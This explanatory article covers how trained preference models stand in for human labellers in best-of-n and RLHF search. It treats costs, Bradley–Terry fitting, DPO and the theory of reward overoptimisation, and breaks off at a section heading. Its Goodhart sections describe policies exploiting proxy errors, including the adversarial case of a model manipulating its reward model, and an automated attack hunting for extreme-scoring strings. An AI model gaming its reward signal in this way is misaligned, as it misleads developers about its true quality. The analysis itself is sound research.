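# Using a trained preference model in place of human labellers during search

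## How a trained preference model takes the place of human labellers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's preferences between its outputs. Developers trained early versions of ChatGPT and Claude this way. A system that searches for good outputs generates far more candidates than people can read, so developers first collect human comparisons ("this answer is better than that one"), train a model to predict them, and use that model to score the candidates. Researchers call it a preference model, or a reward model when it gives each output a score. They also call it a proxy because it stands in for the people whose judgements it predicts.

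The policy is the model that generates the candidates, and the base policy is that model before any optimisation against the proxy. A search is any procedure that generates candidates and favours those with high proxy scores.

### One search from start to finish

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents an open recipe. In its inner loop, the policy, a language model with eight billion parameters, writes sixteen answers to each prompt. Half are generated at a higher sampling temperature (a setting for how much chance enters the choice of each word) so that the answers differ. The proxy, a second model of about the same size, takes each answer together with the prompt and returns a single number, and a program then sorts these numbers.

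The next step depends on what the search is for. If a user is waiting, the program can return the highest-scoring answer and discard the other fifteen. Dong and colleagues wanted to train the policy, so their program stored the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a pair, one preferred and one rejected. They did this for 20,000 prompts, trained the policy on the pairs, and repeated the process twice with new prompts. Over the three rounds, the preference model ranked all 960,000 answers.

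Without a preference model, human labellers would have to pick the best and worst of sixteen answers to each prompt. They would do this by comparing pairs, because raters struggle to give absolute scores and find it easier to choose between two answers. This takes at least 22 comparisons per prompt, even for a labeller who never contradicts an earlier choice, or at least 440,000 per round of 20,000 prompts.

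Estimates of the price of a human label vary a lot. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts a human comparison at $1.30 to $1.55 in labour alone, against one or two cents for a comparison that language models both write and label. The 2025 paper on *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a series of reward models, estimates only $0.10 to $0.70 for each human label. At these prices for human labels, a round would cost about $44,000 to $680,000, which a large AI company could pay but most open-source projects could not.

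Time is the harder limit. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how individual people judge responses, 21 evaluators took just under a minute per judgement. At that rate, one round would take about 7,000 hours of work. Long answers to difficult questions take much longer to judge, and annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) spent 419 seconds on each pair. The Skywork annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, and at that pace one round would take roughly three to four years.

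A bigger workforce would shorten this, but not to the speed of a training run, so labelling would still be too slow for a search that needs a judgement before its next step. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Lambert also says that buyers should expect to throw out a good part of the early batches and that they have to book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

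Human labellers could compare just one pair per prompt, which would cut a round to 20,000 comparisons, or seven to ten weeks at the Skywork pace. But this would no longer be a search, because nobody would have picked the best of sixteen responses to each prompt.

### Fitting the proxy to human comparisons

The standard method uses a formula from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring output a to output b depends only on the gap between their scores:

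P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The formula therefore allows for disagreement among labellers, most of all when the scores are close.

To build the proxy, developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in a small layer that outputs one number. They then feed it pairs from the human comparisons and adjust its weights so that the labellers' actual choices become as probable as possible under the formula. For a single pair, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is the negative log-likelihood of the choice the labeller made:

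loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and the weights barely change. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the weights change much more. According to Lambert, developers usually go through the data only once because more passes lead to overfitting.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it, and a score has no natural zero. Since labellers compare answers to the same prompt, their choices also don't establish whether an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 3 on another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to shift each proxy reward model's scores so that the base policy averaged zero before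 comparing the proxies.

Giving each output a single score also rules out circular preferences. If a tends to beat b and b tends to beat c, then a must tend to beat c, but real groups of labellers may not be this consistent. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) allows for circular preferences and looks for a policy whose answers beat those of any other policy, which is a weaker requirement than maximising a score that everyone shares.

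A proxy for this more general setting compares two outputs directly and predicts which is better. Dong and colleagues also trained a model of this kind. It receives the prompt and two outputs labelled A and B, and its probabilities of replying "A" or "B" give the preference. They randomised the order of the outputs during training because such a model may favour whichever comes first. On RewardBench, a benchmark of output pairs where the better one is known, this pairwise model got 94.7% of the reasoning pairs right, against 86.4% for the model that scores one output at a time. In the other three categories, the two models were within two percentage points of each other.

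They used the single-output scorer for the search anyway, mostly because it needs fewer passes through the model. Scoring sixteen answers takes sixteen passes, whereas comparing every possible pair would take 120 comparisons. A numerical score also let them subtract a penalty for length, which is awkward to do with a verdict of "A" or "B".

### Selecting by score, or training on it

The simplest search leaves the policy alone and selects. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The user then sees answers from a different distribution than the base policy's, and the usual measure of how different is the KL divergence: the average, over the answers that come out of the search, of the logarithm of how much more probable the search has made them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the textbook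 value is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula above can be derived by ranking every answer the base policy could give by its proxy score, with u as the fraction of them that a given answer beats. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1, and the formula is the average logarithm of that density. For n = 16 it gives 1.8 nats, so a typical selected answer is about six times as probable as it was under the base policy. For n = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats. Because the growth is logarithmic, going from 16 answers to 1,000 takes more than sixty times as much work but only about triples the divergence.

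Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Its true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, where drawing the same text twice is very unlikely.

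The alternative is to change the policy itself. Fine-tuning it on the winners of a best-of-n selection is one way, which practitioners call rejection sampling. Reinforcement learning is another: the policy writes an answer, the proxy scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so, over many thousands of steps. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting from the base policy, so that the training maximises

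average of r(y) − β · KL(policy, base policy)

where y is an answer and β sets the weight of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies the base policy's probability of each answer by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. This is a steep function. With β = 0.1, the value Dong and colleagues used, an answer that scores half a point more than another gains a factor of about 150 in relative odds. It gains the same factor if the half point is the proxy's mistake.

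Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate scoring step during training. It turns the solution around: if the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the policy, as β times the logarithm of policy probability over base probability, plus a constant for each prompt. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula and the constant cancels, because only differences count. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to the policy:

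loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the policy's probability for an answer, π₀ is the base policy's, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). DPO needs only labelled pairs, and it works the same way whether a person or a proxy labelled them. Dong and colleagues chose DPO partly because the usual reinforcement learning algorithm keeps four large models in memory at once.

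Training can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection does. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites a reinforcement learning run at Anthropic that went past 25 nats of KL divergence. KL figures for the two methods do not measure the same amount of optimisation, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and they advise against comparing methods by KL.

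### Four ways to supply the labels

Whichever way a search uses its labels, the labels have to come from somewhere, and four arrangements cover most of what researchers have tried.

| Arrangement | Answers that people compare | What labels the policy's new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old comparisons only | A fixed set from before training | Nothing: the policy learns from the old pairs |
| Frozen proxy | A fixed set from before training | A proxy that stays the same throughout |
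| Refreshed proxy | The old set, plus new answers from the current policy at intervals | A proxy that developers retrain after each collection |
| Live labels | The current policy's answers, all through the search | People, usually together with a constantly updated proxy |

A frozen proxy contains no new human information, so it is not obvious that it should work better than the old comparisons it was trained on. Xiong and colleagues hypothesise that telling a good answer from a bad one may be easier to learn than writing a good one, so the proxy generalises further from the same data than the policy would.

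A refresh repeats the whole cycle, which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) divides into collecting comparisons on the policy's outputs, retraining the proxy, and optimising the policy against the new proxy. How often this happens depends on the budget. Xiong and colleagues describe companies that did it about once a week, with crowdworkers talking to the latest model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues refreshed after every 25,600 comparisons in their periodic version.

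Even with live labels, their method leaves most of the judging to the proxy, but the proxy's training data is never more than a batch or so behind the policy. For each prompt in a batch of 64, the policy writes sixteen answers, and the labeller compares two of them, picked at random. The labeller in these experiments was itself a large reward model, standing in for people. The proxy updates on the labeller's choices. The policy then trains on the pair the labeller saw and on the two answers that the proxy scores highest and lowest of the sixteen. After that, it trains on a further 64 prompts that the labeller never sees.

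Papers use "offline" in two senses, which can mislead readers. Xiong and colleagues call learning from a frozen proxy "offline" because it needs no new human labels, even though the policy keeps generating new answers. Asghari and colleagues call the same arrangement "offline RLHF". Other authors reserve "offline" for training solely on old comparisons.

### Old comparisons, new answers

A frozen proxy learned from comparisons of answers that the base policy or some other model wrote. The search uses it to score new answers, which differ more from the training answers the further the search goes. Coverage is how well the training comparisons represent the answers the search will reach. It is never complete, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

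Many models have to work on data unlike their training data, but the proxy is unusual because its own scores produce the new data. Suppose sixteen answers are equally good, and the proxy's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The errors average out to zero over the sixteen, but the winner's error is about +1.8 points because the search picks the answer with the highest score. Training repeats this process, and each time the policy learns to write more of whatever the proxy scored too high.

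The same problem appears in Xiong and colleagues' analysis of how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. One term in that gap is the proxy's average overestimate on the trained policy's own answers, which is hard to bound because the proxy's errors and the answers it scores both depend on the old comparisons. A proxy can also pass a test on held-out comparisons and still overrate what the search finds later, because the held-out answers come from the old distribution too. If the search goes on long enough, the proxy's score may keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation.

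## Theory: how far a search can go before the proxy misleads it

A search that picks the highest-scoring answer tends to return one the proxy overrates. The answers may still improve as the search continues, but by less than the scores suggest. The theory of overoptimisation covers when their quality starts to fall and how much searching that takes.

### Selecting on noise

Suppose the proxy's score is an answer's true quality X plus an error Z, where X and Z are independent, normally distributed and average zero. If the search returns an answer with score s, its expected true quality is

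E[X, given a score of s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues use this formula as the simplest model of a misled search. Half of the apparent gain is real if quality and error have the same standard deviation, but only a tenth is real if the error's standard deviation is three times as large.

In best-of-16 with both standard deviations equal to one, the winner scores about 2.5 on average, but its true quality averages only about 1.25. A perfect proxy would have picked an answer with a true quality of about 1.8 on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

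But the winner is still better than a random answer, and a longer search improves it further. In best-of-1,000, the winner scores about 4.6 and has a true quality of about 2.3. True quality makes up a constant, positive share of the gain in score, so a higher score always goes with higher expected quality. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved more generally in *Whether or Where?* that if the errors are normal and independent of quality, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows, however quality varies within a bounded range. Gao and colleagues did see true quality fall in their experiments, so they concluded that something other than this kind of noise was involved.

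### Errors that grow away from the training data

In the noise model, the errors are equally large for every answer. A real proxy should be more accurate on answers like the ones people compared than on unfamiliar ones, and this difference is enough to make quality fall.

Suppose nine in ten of the base policy's answers are familiar to the proxy, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on these answers and 2 on the rest. True quality has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one in both groups, so the unfamiliar answers are no worse on average. By the formula above, a familiar answer's expected true quality is 80% of its proxy score, while an unfamiliar answer's is only 20%.

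| Proxy score | Share of answers with this score that are unfamiliar | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 45% | 1.59 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.03 |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 1.60 |

Very high scores come almost entirely from the group with large errors, so an answer that scores 5 is worse on average than one that scores 2. About one answer in 800 scores above 5, so a search through a thousand candidates can find one. Average quality rises again at still higher scores, but only about one answer in 60,000 scores above 8.

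Errors away from the training data can also be systematic. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. The search will then produce answers far longer than any in those comparisons. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a 2018 taxonomy of the law, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call failures like the length example extremal, and they call selection on noise regressional. Gao and colleagues think that extremal errors caused most of the decline in their experiments.

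The taxonomy has two more forms. In the causal form, the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect this form to look much like noise. In the adversarial form, the policy manipulates the proxy. The researchers thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and they warn that the trends they measured may not hold once models can.

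### The ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Even a proxy that makes the best possible use of its training data can only take a search so far. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and their true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. People have compared M pairs of responses, chosen without any knowledge of their quality or of the prompt to come. The policy may move at most K nats of KL divergence from a base policy that knows nothing about quality. The average gain over the base policy then satisfies

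gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any function f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). Take f to be t times the amount by which quality exceeds its mean, for some positive number t. Quality is normal under the base policy, so the logarithm comes to t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

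gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from the data follows from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses that people have compared, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

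The table below gives the limits if one response in a thousand is relevant to a prompt. The last column is the number of samples at which best-of-n reaches the KL divergence in the third column.

| Comparisons (M) | Ceiling on the gain | KL needed to reach it | Best-of-n with that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2.9σ | 4.1 nats | n ≈ 165 |
| 300,000 | 3.6σ | 6.4 nats | n ≈ 1,600 |
| 3,000,000 | 4.2σ | 8.7 nats | n ≈ 16,000 |

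With 300,000 comparisons, searching more than about 1,600 samples cannot raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only about a sixth, and the search would need ten times as many samples to make use of them. A ceiling of 5σ would require about 134 million comparisons.

The ceiling is also optimistic because it assumes perfect knowledge of every response that people compared. If each response appears in only one pair, we know only that a winner beat one other response, which puts it just 0.56σ above average, however many pairs there are. To show that gains roughly as large as the ceiling are possible, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a small set of about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. With p = 0.001, their guarantee for this design applies only with at least eight million comparisons.

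A practitioner could check some of the assumptions but not the most important one. Aouad and colleagues tested the assumption that scores are normally distributed, using a large reward model's scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, so exceptional responses may be rarer than the model assumes. The share p is harder to check, since it stands in for how well a comparison on one prompt carries over to another. Nobody can count it, because a real proxy learns from features that responses share and not from a list of responses. A developer can, however, train proxies on increasing numbers of comparisons and measure how the best achievable gain grows. When Aouad and colleagues did this with a simulated labeller, the gain grew roughly as the model predicts, with the square root of log M.

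The ideal proxy scores each response by its expected quality given all the comparisons (the posterior mean). However a policy chooses its responses, its average score under this proxy equals its average true quality. Searching further therefore never lowers average quality, and the gains level off. Quality can decline only if the proxy is overconfident about responses far from its data.

Overconfidence does no harm if it is the same for every answer. In the example where half of the gain is real, halving every score would correct the proxy without changing which answer wins. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar answers, the correction multiplies familiar scores by 0.8 and unfamiliar ones by 0.2. A familiar answer that scores 2 then beats an unfamiliar one that scores 5, by 1.6 to 1, and the decline disappears.

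### Two proxies with the same largest error

The location of the proxy's errors matters as much as their size. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows this with a model small enough to compute exactly, in which two proxies score the base policy's five possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
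| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Each proxy's largest overestimate is 0.9. Proxy A makes it on output e, which the base policy produces once in 200 attempts, and Proxy B makes it on output a, which comes up half the time. Best-of-n gives these average true rewards:

| n | With Proxy A | With Proxy B |
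|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With Proxy A, a short search mostly replaces the worthless output a with b and c, which the proxy scores about right. A longer search finds d and e often enough for them to be selected. With Proxy B, even a second sample does harm, because it makes the worthless output more likely to be among the samples.

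Training against the proxy gives the same pattern. In Wahi's exact solution of KL-penalised optimisation, the true reward with Proxy A rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as the penalty weight β shrinks to 0.05. Restricting the policy to a family meant to stand in for what a prompt can do helps with Proxy A, where the true reward is still 0.60 at the family's limit, but not with Proxy B, where it is only 0.04.

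A handful of human judgements would reveal Proxy B's flaws, because its average squared error on the base policy's outputs is 0.41. Proxy A's is 0.016, so it would look like a good proxy in the same test, even though its errors ruin any search beyond about a hundred samples.

The KL divergence doesn't measure how much the proxy overrates a policy either. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely under the base policy and equally worthless, but the proxy gives one of them a full point, so it overrates the base policy by 0.33 on average. It overrates a policy 0.28 nats from the base by only 0.15, because that policy produces the overrated output less often. It overrates another policy, just 0.013 nats from the base, by 0.40.

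Gui and colleagues give an exact condition for best-of-n. Rank all the answers the base policy could give by proxy score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at quantile u. The true quality that best-of-n achieves is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

This formula depends only on the ranking, so stretching or compressing the scores changes nothing. As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ moves to the top of the ranking. With 64 samples, almost half of the winners come from the top 1% of answers. An error confined to that 1% hardly matters when searching through ten candidates, but matters a lot with a hundred. Gui and colleagues proved that V(n) can fall only if Q turns downwards somewhere, and that V never has more turning points than Q.

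Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline (as with Proxy A), decline from the start (as with Proxy B), and decline followed by improvement. True quality can also turn more than once, although they state that it can turn at most once whatever the true reward looks like. Suppose that the bottom half of the ranking is worthless, the answers between there and the top 1% are good, and the top 1% are worthless except the top 0.01%, which are good. Best-of-n then improves, collapses at around a thousand samples and recovers by a million. A developer who sees quality start to fall can't be sure that it will keep falling unless they know something about the shape of Q.

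### Average error, coverage and pessimism

Nobody knows Q for a real proxy up to the very top of its range, so Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what guarantees follow from two simpler numbers. One is ε², the average squared difference between the proxy's score and true quality over the base policy's answers to a prompt. The other is a coverage coefficient C, which compares the base policy with some better policy. C is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the better policy's answers. If the base policy is right once in a hundred attempts, and the better policy gives only correct answers in the same relative proportions as the base policy, then C is 100.

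Coverage here means coverage by the base policy, not by the comparisons used to train the proxy. The two correspond when people compared the base policy's own answers, which is also when developers have the best chance of making ε² small.

With quality on a scale from zero to one, and leaving out constant factors, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

C · log(1/ε) / n + √(n · ε²)

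The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term is the loss caused by the proxy's errors. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable as it was under the base policy, so even if all the extra probability goes to the answers with the worst errors, the average error rises from ε to no more than √n · ε.

The best n balances the two terms and is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall of about (C·ε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n does fall this far short in some cases, and that no method can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of √(C·ε²). With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.01, the best n is around 460. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n then falls short by about 0.22, while a method that matched the theoretical limit would fall short by about 0.1.

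They designed a method that does match it, up to a constant. It applies pessimism, the principle that a search should distrust high estimates it has little evidence for. Where the usual KL penalty multiplies an answer's probability by exp(score/β), their method multiplies it by

max{0, (score − λ)/β}

where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. This comes from replacing the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which punishes large increases in probability much more heavily. With a cutoff of zero, an answer that scores 1.0 gains only a factor of two over one that scores 0.5, instead of the factor of about 150 under a KL penalty with β = 0.1. A single large error can therefore attract much less probability, and the guarantee holds however many samples the method draws.

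In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of the pessimistic method depended on how good the proxy was. Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, answered school mathematics problems, and the search drew 8,192 answers to each. With the weakest proxy, best-of-n cut accuracy by 12% relative to the base policy, whereas the pessimistic method raised it by 4%. With the strongest proxy, best-of-n raised accuracy by 64% and the pessimistic method by only 53%. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case, which requires known answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the method is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. They instead train a second network on typical answers to predict the proxy's internal features. The worse the network's predictions for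 an answer, the more they lower its score.

A developer can estimate ε² only roughly. People would have to rate a random sample of the base policy's answers on the same scale as the proxy's scores, and comparisons don't establish such a scale. The estimate is easier to make on tasks with right and wrong answers. C depends on a better policy that nobody has yet, and it varies from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues say that it may be impossible to know the n at which best-of-n starts to do harm. Their formula is more useful for seeing how the risk grows. To search four times as many candidates at the same risk, a developer has to halve the proxy's typical error.

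### Rare but enormous errors

Huang and colleagues assume that scores and true quality stay within fixed limits. This assumption makes a KL penalty useful, at least for small changes. Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors lie in a range of width W, a policy d nats from the base can add at most W·√(d/2) to the average overestimate. With W = 2, this bound is 0.2 at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 2, a limit the error range already guarantees.

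Many reward models have no fixed limits on their scores, so even this protection can disappear. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. It proves that, for such errors, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy score, an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, and no more true quality than the base policy.

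The construction leaves the policy almost unchanged but makes it occasionally give an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for large t. The new policy gives answers that score above 10,000 one time in a thousand, which raises the average score by at least 10. The base policy gives such answers once in a trillion attempts, but this difference counts toward the KL divergence only one time in a thousand, so the divergence is about 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The construction fails if the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. Answers that score above 100 are then so improbable that giving them a tenth of the time would produce a divergence of about 500 nats.

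Heavy-tailed errors also make plain selection less reliable. Suppose one answer in ten is correct, and the proxy's score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus an independent error. The chance that an answer with a given score is correct depends on how the errors are distributed. The table compares normal errors, Laplace errors (whose probability falls by a constant factor with each extra point) and errors from a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, all with a scale of one.

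| Proxy score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 23% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 91% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 23% | 14% |

A wrong answer needs an error one point larger than a correct answer's to reach the same score. With normal errors, that extra point becomes less likely as the score rises, so a very high score is strong evidence that the answer is correct. With Laplace errors, the extra point is always equally unlikely, so the evidence stops improving. With heavy-tailed errors, an extra point makes a huge error barely less likely, so an extreme score is almost no evidence and the answer is little better than a random one. Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-n behaves in these three ways in general, provided quality is bounded and independent of the errors.

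El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise proved that the tail of the error distribution determines the outcome. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is merely useless and strong when it is harmful.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality grows without limit as the KL penalty relaxes. The result requires the errors to be independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice. They suspect that this lack of independence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

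It doesn't take much dependence to break the guarantee. In one of their examples, true quality is normal with a standard deviation of one. The proxy is exactly right about answers with a quality above 1 or below −1, but on those in between it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all of the extreme scores come from the middling answers, so a hard search can't find anything much better than 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but a normal error favours the best of the middling answers, which makes it 1.)

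The result is worse if bad answers have the largest errors. Gui and colleagues simulated proxies with normally distributed errors of this kind, on answers whose true quality ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 and averaged zero. In four out of six cases, quality clearly declined within 512 samples, and in the worst case best-of-512 did worse than picking an answer at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) are more optimistic in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, where they find that dependence between quality and errors doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. Gui and colleagues' simulation shows that this can't be true of every kind of dependence and every measure of harm.

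Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models for heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal-looking scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were less clear but still consistent with light tails. They then used an automated attack to look for strings with extreme scores. The best string it found scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it one time in a hundred would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02.

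These tests took about 13 hours on a single graphics processor, so a practitioner could repeat them. They make the most extreme failure look unlikely for such models, but they measure the tail of the scores, while the theorems depend on the tail of the errors. For tasks with checkable answers, Gui and colleagues recommend a more direct test, which is to plot the scores of the wrong answers alone and see how quickly these answers become rarer as the score rises. Neither test can detect a heavy tail that starts beyond the sample or show whether the errors are independent of quality.

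### Checking the top of the ranking

Because best-of-n depends only on Q, a developer can measure the relevant part of Q instead of making assumptions about tails. Gui and colleagues propose an audit that needs a pool of answers to each prompt and a correct verdict on each answer. It compares the proxy's top-ranked answers with the average answer to the same prompt. If the top-ranked answers are worse, the developer uses half of the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to check whether the limit helps.

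The audit used public data with 32 answers per prompt and covered 65 combinations of task and proxy. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all were in code generation. This is reassuring for searches of up to 32 samples, but it is weak evidence about longer ones. Gui and colleagues proved that no finite pool of answers can show that quality keeps rising in searches larger than the pool. For example, 32 answers would rarely include one from the top thousandth, so an error there would usually go unseen.

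Another of their experiments shows how easily a proxy can end up scoring unfamiliar inputs. A reward model from the Tulu series scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When it received the problem along with the answer, its top 1% of answers were 5 percentage points more accurate than average, and best-of-n accuracy showed no clear decline up to n = 256. When it received only the answer, its top 1% were 3 points less accurate than average, and best-of-n accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 points by n = 256. Hiding the problem but keeping the usual format removed most of this decline, so the cause was probably the unfamiliar format and not the missing information.

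When a task's answers can't be checked, people have to judge them, but they don't need to judge the whole pool. A developer who wants to know whether best-of-1,000 is still safe can show people its winners next to the winners of best-of-16 and ask which are better. About 400 new comparisons, far fewer than it takes to train a proxy, are enough to measure the preference to within five percentage points.

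## How accurate the proxy has to be

Developers usually summarise a proxy's quality by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the labeller's preferred answer higher. Measuring this takes a few hundred comparisons and no training run. The accuracy needed depends on how the search uses the scores, but an idealised calculation gives a starting point.

### From accuracy to gain in an ideal case

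Suppose that, across the policy's answers to a prompt, proxy score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Take two answers at random. The difference between their scores and the difference between their qualities also have correlation ρ, and the proxy ranks the pair correctly if both differences have the same sign. The probability of this is

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

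The gain from best-of-n depends on the same correlation, ρ. An answer that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected quality ρ·s standard deviations above average. With 16 answers, the highest score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge would improve quality by an average of 1.77 standard deviations and the proxy would improve it by 1.77ρ. The proxy achieves the same fraction, ρ, of a perfect judge's gain for every n.

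| Pairwise accuracy | Share of a perfect judge's gain | Gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations | Answers a perfect judge would need for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 0.55 | 2 |
| 65% | 45% | 0.80 | 3 |
| 70% | 59% | 1.04 | 4 |
| 75% | 71% | 1.25 | 6 |
| 80% | 81% | 1.43 | 8 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.68 | 13 |

The first few points of accuracy above chance help the most. Going from 50% to 60% brings 31% of the possible gain, while going from 90% to 100% brings only 5%. Searching more is a poor substitute for accuracy. Picking from 1,000 answers with a 60% proxy gains 1.0 standard deviation, slightly less than picking from 16 with a 70% proxy.

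In the earlier example, where quality and error had equal standard deviations, the proxy was 75% accurate. Only half of the winner's apparent gain was real (ρ² = 0.5), but the search achieved 71% of the gain that a perfect judge would have achieved (ρ ≈ 0.71).

In this ideal case, any proxy that beats chance improves the results, and a longer search never makes them worse. With a real proxy, both claims can fail, as the theory of overoptimisation shows. The table also assumes that the developer measures accuracy on random pairs of the policy's own answers and knows which answer in each pair is truly better, but most published accuracy figures meet neither condition.

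### The same proxy, two accuracies

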